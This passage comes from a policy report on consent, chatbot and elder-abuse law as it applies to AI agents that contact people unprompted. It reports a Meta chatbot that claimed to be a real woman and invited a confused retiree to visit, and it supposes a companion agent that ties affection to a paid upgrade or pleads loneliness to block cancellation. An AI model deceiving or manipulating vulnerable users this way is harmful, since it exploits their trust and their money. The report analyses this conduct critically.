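The law also complicates the first call described earlier, in which an agent asks the father's permission. On his landline, that call may fit within the three-call allowance if it doesn't promote the service. On a mobile, the company would need his consent before the agent could call to ask for it. The company could rely on the daughter to pass on his consent to a single call, but it would be safer to have an employee dial his number and speak to him, because the ban on artificial voices wouldn't apply.

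### Whether AI calls need stricter consent

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, and its allies told the FCC in comments on the 2024 disclosure proposal that many calls using generative AI did not need extra consent and that only some should require it. Distinguishing between calls makes sense because a synthetic voice that reads out a school closure gives the listener the same information as a recording would, while an agent that chats can draw out private details and adapt what it says to the answers. Someone who agreed to "automated calls" a few years ago may have expected only recordings.

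Businesses reply that consent rules already cost them a lot and can keep useful messages from people who want them. In comments on the FCC's September draft, banks and utilities complained about processing refusals by hand. One commenter accused some recipients of wording refusals ambiguously so that software would miss them and the recipients could sue. These complaints are persuasive for a bank that sends millions of alerts, but less so for a check-in service, which can ask someone once and then talk to them every day for years.

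The two sides disagree most sharply about political calls. In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political organisations call mobiles using artificial voices without consent. It argued that this would help them reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the present rules restrict free speech. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out the National Consumer Law Center's objection that people would get more unwanted calls and more imitations of familiar voices. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the FCC could decide as soon as late October. Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply under the proposal, but they don't protect people who simply don't want a machine to call them.

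### Automated calls in the UK and the European Union

British and EU law on automated calls is narrower, because it covers only marketing. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 allows marketing by automated calling systems "without human intervention" only to people who have consented beforehand. The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations of 2003 similarly require the subscriber to the line to have told the caller that they consent. The British rule has the same weakness as the American one, because the subscriber may not be the person who answers the phone. For example, a daughter who pays for her father's line may be the subscriber.

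Neither law gives the recipient a fixed sum per call, so 30 calls would not automatically entitle someone to $15,000. Regulators can fine companies, and people can claim compensation for harm.

A check-in call that sells nothing falls outside both the British and the European marketing rules. In the United States, it would need consent from the first call to a mobile, or after the first three calls to a landline. But a British or European operator that records how the father slept and whether he sounded low is handling information about his health. Data protection law requires a specific legal justification for that, which the daughter's agreement to the company's terms would not provide.

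## What do chatbot and consumer laws say about unprompted messages?

In the United States, the laws that most directly address unprompted chatbot messages protect children. In 2027, Washington, California and New York will begin to restrict messages that draw young users back to a companion app. Adults will mostly get a notice that they are talking to a machine. An adult harmed by such messages would usually have to rely on general consumer law or, in the European Union, the AI Act.

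### Washington's rule on prompting users to return

Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The version the state's House passed, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), lists eight of these techniques, starting with "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". The Senate later amended the bill, but the law firm Hunton's summary of the signed law also lists this technique first.

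A companion app that writes "I'm here if you need to talk" to a 15-year-old who has gone quiet would probably break this rule. A message saying a new quiz is ready probably wouldn't, because it offers neither emotional support nor companionship. The rule applies only if the chatbot is directed at minors or the company knows the user is under 18, so a company with a general audience has a reason not to ask users their age.

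The law covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It has narrow exclusions for customer-service bots, video-game characters, smart speakers and school tools. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), a smart speaker is exempt only if it neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke an emotional response. ElliQ, which is designed to keep people company, would probably not be exempt.

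The law probably covers check-in calls too. It defines a user as someone who interacts with the chatbot for personal use, which describes the father in the earlier example even though his daughter pays. A service that phones him in Washington would have to say at the start of every call that the voice isn't human, which the federal rules on automated calls don't require. But the ban on prompting users to return doesn't protect him, because he is an adult.

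Both Washington's attorney general and individuals can sue. The law sets no fixed sum per violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Individuals can recover their actual losses, which a court may triple. Because they sue under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which compensates injury to "business or property", a teenager who was upset by the messages but spent no money may have little to claim.

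### Oregon, California and New York

California passed the first of these laws, SB 243, in 2025. It requires notices and a plan for responding to users who mention suicide, but it has no rule on re-engagement messages. Oregon passed SB 1546 in March 2026. California passed a stricter law for children, SB 1119, in September, and New York passed S. 9051-B in October.

| Law | Users its contact rules protect | Rule on re-engagement | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Enforcement |
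|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Known minors and users of chatbots directed at minors | Reasonable measures against prompting a return for emotional support or companionship | Everyone, at the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | Attorney general and individuals, for actual losses |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | No general ban, but limits on rewards, guilt and simulated dependence | Adults who might think it was human; all minors | Individuals, for at least $1,000 per violation |
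| California SB 243, since January 2026 | None | None | Anyone who might think it was human; every three hours for known minors | Individuals, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Children, or all users if the company doesn't check ages | Push notifications off by default; no suggesting that a child needs to return frequently | Periodic notices to children | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
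| New York S. 9051-B, from January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | No unprompted questions about emotions | A separate law requires regular notices | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses unprompted contact mainly to define companion chatbots. A chatbot counts as a companion, and so falls under the law, only if it remembers the user, keeps up a personal dialogue and asks "unprompted or unsolicited questions" about emotional topics. For minors, companies must take reasonable measures against reward systems meant to maximise use, which could include daily log-in rewards like Replika's. They must also prevent the chatbot from simulating emotional dependence on a minor, so a message such as "I've been so lonely without you" could break the law, though a neutral reminder would not.

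Oregon's law doesn't define a single violation. If an app sends a teenager an unlawful message every day for 30 days, a court could award $1,000 for the whole campaign or $1,000 for each message, a total of $30,000. The law also excludes software used solely to support patient or resident care "in a facility", so an AI companion in a care home might not be covered by rules that would apply to the same software in a private flat.

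California's new law is more specific about notifications. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to turn push notifications off for children, and only a parent can turn them on. They stay off if no parent has linked an account. This setting doesn't cover texts or phone calls, but a company that switched to texts would still have to prevent its chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

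SB 1119 also deletes the earlier law's duties toward known minors, such as reminders to take a break. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws passed this year. The new protections for children don't start until 1 July, so California may have neither set of protections for six months.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) goes furthest. It bans twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour toward minors, including unprompted questions about the user's emotions and claims to have a personal relationship with them. The law also bars chatbots from using personal or health information from an earlier session. An unprompted "Did you make up with your dad?" could therefore break two of these rules if the argument came up in an earlier session.

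The law may also affect services for older people. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in writing or sound, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A company may offer the banned features only after checking that the user isn't a minor, and it can't just take the user's word. If a check-in agent asks an old man in New York about his bad knee, it is using health information from an earlier call. Read literally, the law would have the strange result that the operator must first verify that he is over 17, because it protects every user until the company has checked their age.

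### Other states and federal law

*Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. They include Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island. Hawaii had also passed one by July, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). More may follow, since the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) lists about 126 bills in 37 states this year.

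Congress could override some of these laws. *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, though this arguably wouldn't cover rules about which messages a finished product may send. In June the White House was also negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal online safety laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). But Congress had still done little to regulate AI by 28 October, when New York's governor signed S. 9051-B (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Companies therefore have to prepare for the state laws.

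*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a separate federal bill on children's chatbots that would require notices, mental health safeguards, and breaks after three hours of continuous use. A House committee approved it as part of a larger package. The break requirement would not stop a chatbot from messaging a child who has already put the phone away.

### Whether adults with impaired capacity should get the same protection

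Washington's ban on manipulative techniques protects only people under 18, but some adults find a chatbot that pretends to be lonely as hard to resist as children do. A person with dementia may sometimes forget that the caller is a machine, and may feel obliged to keep talking if it says it misses them. A 17-year-old with attentive parents may be better able to ignore such a message.

Many disabled people would object to a law that put them in the same category as children. Suppose a man with a learning disability likes his flirtatious AI companion, which writes to him every morning. A law that took it away because of his diagnosis would deny him a choice about his private life that other adults can make. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others.

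It would also be hard to work out whom the law protected. A company can check a date of birth once, but it has no reliable way to tell whether someone like Ruth has capacity on a given evening. Some companies would probably avoid the risk by turning away anyone with dementia.

Applying the children's rules to adults would ban services that people have asked for. Ruth wants evening calls because she is lonely, so a reminder that her call is at eight prompts her to return for companionship. Washington makes no exception for a child who agrees to such messages, which is reasonable for a child, but the same rule would overrule Ruth's choice.

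Lawmakers could avoid most of these problems by protecting all adults from techniques that few would choose, such as feigned distress when someone tries to leave. In their farewell experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that these techniques kept ordinary adults talking, so a general ban wouldn't single out disabled people. Adults who wanted daily messages could still get them.

California's new law comes close to this for notifications. A company that doesn't want to check ages may apply the children's protections to everyone, which keeps push notifications off until the company knows the user is an adult. Adults who want the messages can then turn them on with a little effort, and everyone else is spared having to find the setting that stops them. This default would help someone like Ruth only if she made the choice herself, not if her daughter made it while setting up the account.

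### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whatever the customer's age. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

A single unwanted notification wouldn't meet the first condition. The case against Linky's constant notifications is stronger, because small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury and the messages were hard to switch off. The second condition is easier to meet in Ruth's case, since she can't reasonably avoid a call if she doesn't realise she may hang up. The operator would reply that its calls comfort many people, and the FTC would have to weigh that benefit against the harm to the people they frighten.

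When a practice is aimed at a particular group, the FTC judges whether it is deceptive by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If a company marketed an AI companion to people with dementia and let them believe it was a human friend, the FTC would judge it from their viewpoint, even if most other adults would recognise it as a machine.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. But it can use them to demand internal documents, which could show whether a company rewards its agent for making contact.

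Ordinary people can't sue under the FTC Act, so they depend on the FTC to bring a case. States also have their own consumer protection laws, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under them, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy. General consumer law can therefore apply to chatbots that the new state laws don't cover, but usually only after somebody has been harmed.

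### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies even if the company didn't intend this, because the Act covers a system's effects as well as its objectives.

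This ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under a separate rule that applies from 2 August 2026, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

The Act protects disabled adults without stopping them from choosing a companion. A company could phone Ruth every evening at her request. Its legal position would be much weaker if its agent took advantage of her confusion to sell her a subscription she couldn't afford. The European Commission's guidelines give a similar example of a mental health chatbot that exploits people's limited intellectual capacities to get them to buy expensive medical products.

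The requirement of significant harm excludes most contact that people merely find annoying. If an agent persuades Ruth to talk ten minutes longer than she wanted, it may have distorted her behaviour, but significant harm would be hard to show. Many such conversations might add up to significant harm, particularly if she stopped seeing friends, but someone would have to notice the pattern and show that the agent caused the harm.

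### Whether companies can tell what is banned

Critics say much of this wording is too vague to follow. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues that undefined terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" would make compliance "a guessing game". Companies might respond by banning harmless conversations or collecting more information about users' ages. Gluck told Levy that New York's law was similarly unclear about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

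This criticism has some merit. New York bans certain behaviour "at any point during" an interaction with the user, but it is debatable whether a message sent to a teenager who hasn't opened the app for a week is part of an interaction. New York's attorney general can issue regulations to clarify such points. Washington's law doesn't give anyone the power to define when a chatbot is "directed to minors", as Gluck notes, so companies may have to wait for a court to decide.

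Business groups also object to how much the laws cover. The Business Council said in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier draft of New York's bill would in effect keep minors from using educational and research tools. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that differing state rules would make compliance harder while doing little to protect children, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Companies also have a commercial interest in narrower laws, and some have tried to get key products exempted, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026).

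Supporters of these laws can reply that consumer law has always relied on broad terms. "Unfair" and "deceptive" are no more exact than "manipulative", and a list of banned phrases would be easy to evade. Washington also requires only "reasonable measures", so a company that tests its chatbot and corrects problems has a defence if an occasional bad message gets through. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported California's new law, which suggests that at least one large company expects to be able to comply.

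Reason Foundation proposed a legal defence for companies that disclose that their chatbot is AI, stop it from claiming to be human and refer suicidal users to help. But the defence, as drafted, appears not to cover violations of the rules on sexual content and manipulative techniques, and those rules contain the terms Reason Foundation calls vague. Its other proposal, to regulate specific product features instead of tone, would do more to fix the vagueness.

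Unprompted messages suit that approach better than most chatbot behaviour. A court may struggle to decide whether praise was excessive, but a company's records can show whether and when it sent a notification, and whether the user had turned notifications on. Such records make California's default setting easy to test. Washington's rule is harder to apply because someone must judge whether a message offered companionship or only mentioned a new quiz.

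## When does contact with a vulnerable adult become abuse or exploitation?

Most unwanted calls are only a nuisance, but in the United States, contact with an older or disabled adult can become abuse when somebody uses it to take their money unfairly, frighten them or cut them off from other people. Legislators wrote the laws against such abuse with relatives, carers and swindlers in mind. These laws apply fairly well to an agent that sells subscriptions to a confused man, but they hardly cover one that wins his affection and takes up his days without costing him any money.

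### How state law defines abuse

Each state has its own elder-abuse law. Most define abuse, neglect and financial exploitation, require certain people to report them, and have an agency called adult protective services (APS) look into the reports. Definitions, age limits and the list of people who must report vary between states. Federal law adds reporting duties in long-term care facilities.

California protects residents aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose physical or mental limitations make it hard for them to carry out normal activities or protect their rights. It counts physical abuse, neglect, abandonment, abduction, isolation and financial abuse as abuse of these adults. Orange County Social Services Agency's *Adult Protective Services (APS) Hotline* (2025), a policy for county staff who take reports, also lists "acts or statements causing mental suffering".

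If someone complains about a calling service, APS can visit the person called and offer help, which a capable adult may refuse. Police and prosecutors deal with crimes under separate statutes, which USC EAGLE's *California State Specific Laws* (2025) lists. The person called can also sue. A complaint may lead to none of these.

### Undue influence and a paid upgrade

Suppose Walter, an 81-year-old Californian with dementia, gets a free call every morning from a companion agent. After five weeks the agent tells him, "I hate having to stop. On the Plus plan we could talk as long as you like." Walter reads out his card number, and the company starts charging him $30 a month.

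In California, taking an older person's property by undue influence is financial abuse. FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025) gives the definition, which is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes someone's free will "and results in inequity". A court must consider four factors:

| Factor | Evidence for Walter | The company's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| His vulnerability | He has dementia, lives alone and often asks the agent what day it is | Nobody told the company about a diagnosis |
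| The influencer's apparent authority | The agent asks about his pills, as a nurse might | It introduced itself as a companion |
| The tactics | It expressed affection just before making the offer | Every free user hears the same offer |
| The fairness of the result | He had forgotten the purchase by lunchtime | $30 is an ordinary price, and he gets the longer calls |

Vulnerability is Walter's strongest point. The court would ask whether the company knew or should have known that he was vulnerable, and the company has five weeks of conversations in which he loses track of the day. His case on authority is weaker because the statute's examples include relatives, care providers and health professionals, but not friends, although the list is open-ended. If the agent spoke in his daughter's cloned voice, he might have trusted it as he trusts her.

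The statute lists affection as a possible tactic, alongside intimidation and coercion. This is awkward for companies that sell companion products, because affection is much of what they offer. A warm voice alone can't be excessive persuasion, or every friendly salesperson would risk breaking the law. Walter's lawyer would do better to stress that the agent tied its affection to the purchase.

The result is Walter's weakest point. Courts can compare the price with what the person received and with what they had previously intended to do with their money. An unfair result alone is not enough. Quinn and Heisler (2019) explain in the training presentation *Undue Influence* that no factor outweighs the others and that a judge need not find all four. But the definition requires inequity, so it is hard to see how Walter could win if the price was fair and he enjoyed the calls.

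Walter would have a much better case if the agent had sold him a five-year subscription in advance for $1,800, or a second subscription because he had forgotten the first. The definition also covers persuading someone to "refrain from acting". If he tried to cancel and the agent pleaded that it would be lonely without him, the company could be using undue influence without selling him anything new.

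Undue influence is usually difficult to prove because it happens "behind closed doors without witnesses" (California Courts, 2024). A calling service, however, may have a transcript of every word. If the service keeps no recordings, it protects its users' privacy, but Walter's family has only his memory as evidence of the sale.

### Whether the company is liable

Nobody can sue the agent, because software isn't a legal person. But the section on financial abuse, which FindLaw also reproduces, applies to any "person or entity" that takes, obtains or retains an older person's property, and Walter's $30 goes to the company. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but a company that profits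 from a sale would struggle to convince them that its software alone was responsible for it.

The company can commit financial abuse without intending any harm. The term covers setting out to defraud Walter or using undue influence, but also taking his money when the company "knew or should have known" that this was likely to harm him. Suppose nobody told the agent to sell to confused people, but it learned from past sales that Walter agrees most readily when he is muddled. His lawyer would ask whether the company had tested for this and whether anyone had looked at the transcripts.

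The word "retains" could matter too. If Walter's daughter sends the company proof of his diagnosis and asks for a refund, the company can no longer claim it didn't know about his condition. Keeping the money might then be abuse even if taking it was not.

According to Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 15657.5*, a California court must award reasonable legal fees to someone who proves that financial abuse more likely than not occurred. This may make it easier to bring a case over $360 a year, which few lawyers would normally take. Further remedies require clear and convincing evidence of recklessness, oppression, fraud or malice.

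Now suppose Walter never pays anything, but talks to the agent for four hours a day and stops going to his lunch club. He has lost no property, so this isn't financial abuse. "Mental suffering" seems closer, but California's definition requires intimidation, threats or harassment, or deception with a malicious intent to cause distress, and the company wants Walter to enjoy himself. Even someone who proves mental suffering may not get enhanced remedies. Counsel Stack's *California § 15657* shows that the section on those remedies covers physical abuse, neglect and abandonment, and doesn't mention mental suffering. Walter would have to turn to general law on negligence, defective products or consumer protection.

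### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, died after setting out to meet a chatbot he believed was a woman. He had had a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), published by Reuters in August 2025, draws on transcripts from his family.

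The chatbot was "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta itself created and offered on Facebook Messenger. It is unclear how Bue found the persona, but he wrote first, sending only the letter "T", apparently a typo. Billie was therefore not a proactive agent, and the case isn't evidence about re-engagement messages.

The chatbot, however, led much of the conversation. Bue called it his sister and suggested that it visit him. It asked whether he was "hinting something more", and later said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". Bue wrote that they should wait and meet first. The chatbot then proposed coming to New Jersey that weekend, and he offered to travel instead. He had told it that he'd had a stroke and was confused. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied "I'm REAL" and gave him an address in New York with a door code.

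His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. Police told the family they couldn't stop him, though they persuaded him to carry a tracking device. Hurrying to the station in the dark, he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

Bue had some warning that he was talking to a machine. A line at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, next to Meta's blue tick for authentic profiles. A direct, truthful answer when he asked if Billie was real would probably have helped him more than either label, and his daughter thinks it would have put him off going. Meta's internal standards did not restrict its chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. Four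 months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter found Billie still doing both.

If California's four factors applied, the evidence on vulnerability and tactics would be strong. The chatbot's persona had no professional authority, but it claimed to be a real woman and had a badge supporting this. But Bue gave it no money or property, so the rules on financial abuse would not help his family. A lawsuit would more likely rest on negligence or a defective product, and Meta could argue that the fall killed him rather than the chat. His family would answer that he would not have been running for a train without the chatbot's invitation.

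No court has decided the question. New York's governor condemned Meta, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, but no lawsuit by Bue's family was publicly known by early December 2026. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Other cases may clarify when companies are responsible for what their chatbots say, though the best-known ones involve children. A Florida mother sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. New Mexico's case against Meta concerns sexual conversations with minors, according to International Business Times UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. In October 2026, the American legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that accuse OpenAI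 of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Even if the families win, a court might expect a company to take more care with children than with a 76-year-old whose confusion it had not noticed.

### Who must report signs of abuse

An agent that talks to someone every day may also hear that somebody else is harming them. Suppose Walter tells it, "My son took my bank card again. I'm not supposed to talk about it."

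California requires mandated reporters to report suspected abuse. They include most people who work with older or disabled adults, according to the California Department of Social Services' *Information For Mandated Reporters*. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 15630*, covers health practitioners, carers and "care custodians", among others. FindLaw's (2025) list of care custodians includes employees of any private agency "providing health services or social services" to older people.

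A nurse or county social worker who reads Walter's words in an alert would clearly have to report them. An employee of the calling company might have to as well, if a daily check on an old man's welfare counts as a social service. The argument for a duty to report is weaker for a companion app that sells entertainment to the general public. The AI agent has no duty to report, because the law applies to people.

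The duty also depends on somebody finding out. A mandated reporter must act after observing abuse, hearing about it from the victim or reasonably suspecting it. The Academy for Professional Excellence (2015), which trains social workers, quotes the legal test for reasonable suspicion, which is whether "a reasonable person in a like position" would suspect abuse from the facts. If no employee reads the transcripts, probably no one at the company knows or suspects anything. Looking for signs of abuse may therefore give a company duties it could otherwise avoid. Lawmakers could remove the incentive not to look by requiring services that record welfare calls to have trained staff review possible disclosures of abuse.

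A mandated reporter who knows of abuse of someone living at home must contact APS or the police by phone or online as soon as practicable, and follow up a phone report in writing within two working days. If the person lives in a care home, the reporter must usually tell the police within two hours. Failing to report is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximums rise to a year and $5,000 if the reporter wilfully fails to report and the abuse leads to death or serious injury.

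Walter could be wrong about his son. People with dementia sometimes believe that relatives are stealing from them when a wallet has only gone missing. California lets doctors, nurses and psychotherapists choose not to file a report about a patient with dementia if they know of no independent evidence and reasonably believe, in their clinical judgment, that no abuse occurred. The exception doesn't cover other care workers, so an employee who counts as a care custodian would have to report what Walter said and leave APS to find out whether it was true.

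People who are not mandated reporters may report abuse but don't have to, according to Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 15631*. Mandated reporters have the same choice about mental suffering, which is not on the list of abuse they must report. An employee who notices that Walter dreads his son's visits could call Adult Protective Services, but the law might not require it if the employee knew nothing else.

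### When the suspected abuser gets the summaries

If Walter's son set up the service, he may get a summary of the call a few minutes after it ends. From a line such as "Walter seemed upset about his bank card," he would know that his father had talked. Before anyone from APS arrived, he could move the money, cancel the calls or pressure Walter to retract what he said.

In California, breaching the confidentiality of an abuse report is a misdemeanour, but a routine summary isn't clearly a report, particularly if the software sends it before any employee knows what Walter said. The son may also have a power of attorney and claim a right to the information. That would be a poor reason to give it to him, since financial abuse can include misusing that authority.

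The company could hold back the summary until a trained person has read the transcript. But if the summary arrives at 9.05 every morning, its absence may alert the son too. The company would reveal less by sending the usual notice that the call took place, without describing the conversation. An innocent son might complain, but missing a day's news of his father is a smaller harm than what a guilty son could do with a day's warning.

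The agent shouldn't question Walter at length, either, because his son may be in the room or listening on another phone. The agent could ask whether this is a good time to talk and whether he would like a person to call him, then pass the matter to staff.

### How much criminals take with AI voices

Criminals can copy a person's voice from a short recording, then phone a grandmother as a grandson who needs bail money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the losses that people reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center:

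| Reports in 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints from people aged 60 or over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion |
| AI-related complaints from people aged 60 or over | 3,143 | $352 million |
| AI-related complaints, all ages | 22,364 | $893 million |
| AI-related "distress" scams with an imitated loved one, all ages | Not given | Over $5 million |

Reported losses among people aged 60 or over rose 59% in a year, while their complaints rose 37%. AI-related cases accounted for $352 million, less than 5% of those losses. That amount can't be treated as losses to cloned voices, because across all ages, distress scams made up well under 1% of AI-related losses, while fake investments made up most of them, at $632 million. In these investment schemes, criminals may use AI to write thousands of different messages or to make a celebrity appear to endorse a fund.

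The true figures are certainly higher, because many people never report fraud and, as the FBI points out, many victims don't realise AI was involved. Someone fooled by a good voice clone may go on believing that a human imitator made the call. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the Federal Trade Commission received reports of $2.4 billion in losses from older people in 2024 but put the true cost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. That wide range shows how little is known about unreported fraud. The FBI has no AI figures for this age group before 2025, so its report can't show whether AI-related losses are growing.

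### Whether routine AI calls make fraud easier to believe

Someone who talks to a friendly AI agent every morning may become less wary of unfamiliar callers. A criminal could also imitate the service by calling a customer, saying "Good morning, it's your daily call," and then claiming that his plan has expired and asking for his card number. If the service had suffered a data breach, the criminal might also know personal details, such as the customer's bad knee and his favorite baseball team.

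The worry is weaker for distress scams. A caller who pretends to be a grandson in trouble relies on the victim's love and fear for the grandson, and daily chats with a voice that identifies itself as a computer do little to make that story more believable. They might even remind people that machines can sound human. This reasoning doesn't apply to calls in a relative's cloned voice.

Regular calls could also prevent some fraud. If Walter mentions that a caller claiming to be from his bank told him to buy gift cards, the agent can warn him or alert someone he has chosen. If the calls relieve his loneliness, they might also make him less likely to stay on the line with a swindler, but the evidence that they relieve loneliness is weak.

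The FBI's figures can't show which effect is larger, because they don't record whether victims were receiving check-in calls. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, since families may buy the calls for people who have already been cheated. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to face a harmless imitation scam at some point, then randomly assign them to start the check-in calls now or in six months. They could then compare how many people in each group gave the fake caller a card number.

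Until somebody does this, the fake service call is the more plausible danger. How well the trick works depends partly on how a company sells its product. A company that never takes payment by phone can tell its users so, and they then have reason to suspect any request for a card number, even in a familiar voice. Walter's company can't give him that warning because it took his card number during a friendly chat.

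## Which safeguards protect the people being contacted?

Walter's company could have prevented his purchase by never taking payment during a chat. Many of the other harms also depend on how a company designs its service: when permission expires, when the agent may call, how it introduces itself and what happens after a refusal. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, though rarely on the older people who receive check-in calls. Others have been recommended but not tested.

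### Permission that expires

The father in the earlier example agreed to chats on Tuesdays and Fridays. If nobody asks him again, that agreement could still be in force three years later, when the company may have a new owner or have started analysing his voice. With an expiry date, the calls stop unless he renews his permission.

Consent that expires only on a set date would not account for earlier changes to the service. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for software agents that have to accept one another's policies, lets consent lapse either on a set date or when the other service's version or capabilities change. A calling service could do the same. The father's permission might last six months but lapse sooner if the company began to score his mood. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends granting access to sensitive systems only for the task at hand and revoking it automatically.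 Both proposals concern software agents, not people who receive phone calls.

Renewing permissions can become a formality when people are asked too often. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents and tried five commercial agents. They point out that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. If a service asked the father to renew four permissions every month, he would face 48 questions a year and might soon agree to everything. Asking twice a year would reduce that to eight. Michael and Roesner also found that commercial agents let people change their permissions later, an option that most of the research proposals overlooked.

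Expiry can also cut off someone who wants the calls. If the father is in hospital on the renewal date, the calls might stop just before he comes home. The service could warn him a few weeks ahead and continue the calls for a short time after the date, but stop summaries and other disclosures on the date itself.

### Limits on hours and frequency

Even with valid permission, an agent can call too early or too often. Code enforces a limit more reliably than a prompt does. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the difference can be by giving eight language models customer-service tasks with simulated users. In some runs, the program blocked optional questions once the model had asked one, two or three. In others, a prompt told the model to ask sparingly. Each question used 1 unit of the user's attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and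 up to 1 more if it was not worth asking. The table gives the average results on scales from 0 to 100.

| Limit on questions | Task reward | Cost to the user's attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| A prompt to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| A cap enforced by the program | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| A cap, with each question checked against the user's earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The prompt reduced the demand on users' attention by 16%. The enforced cap reduced it by 54% and kept about 90% of the reward. But the simulated users had asked for help, so the experiment doesn't show how many unrequested calls a real person would welcome.

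A cap on contacts also needs exceptions. Zhang and colleagues didn't count exchanges that the rules required, such as identity checks. A calling service would need a similar exception for emergencies, but could abuse it by labelling routine calls "urgent welfare checks". The service should therefore count calls, texts and notifications together and publish how often it uses the exception.

Staying under the cap doesn't make a call well timed or useful. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study in which 18 people accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they thought appropriate. The 20 participants in the *ProAgent* (2025) study preferred concrete information, such as arrival times, and often felt needlessly interrupted by general questions about whether they needed help. A daily "Do you need anything?" may therefore waste one of the few calls the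 father allows.

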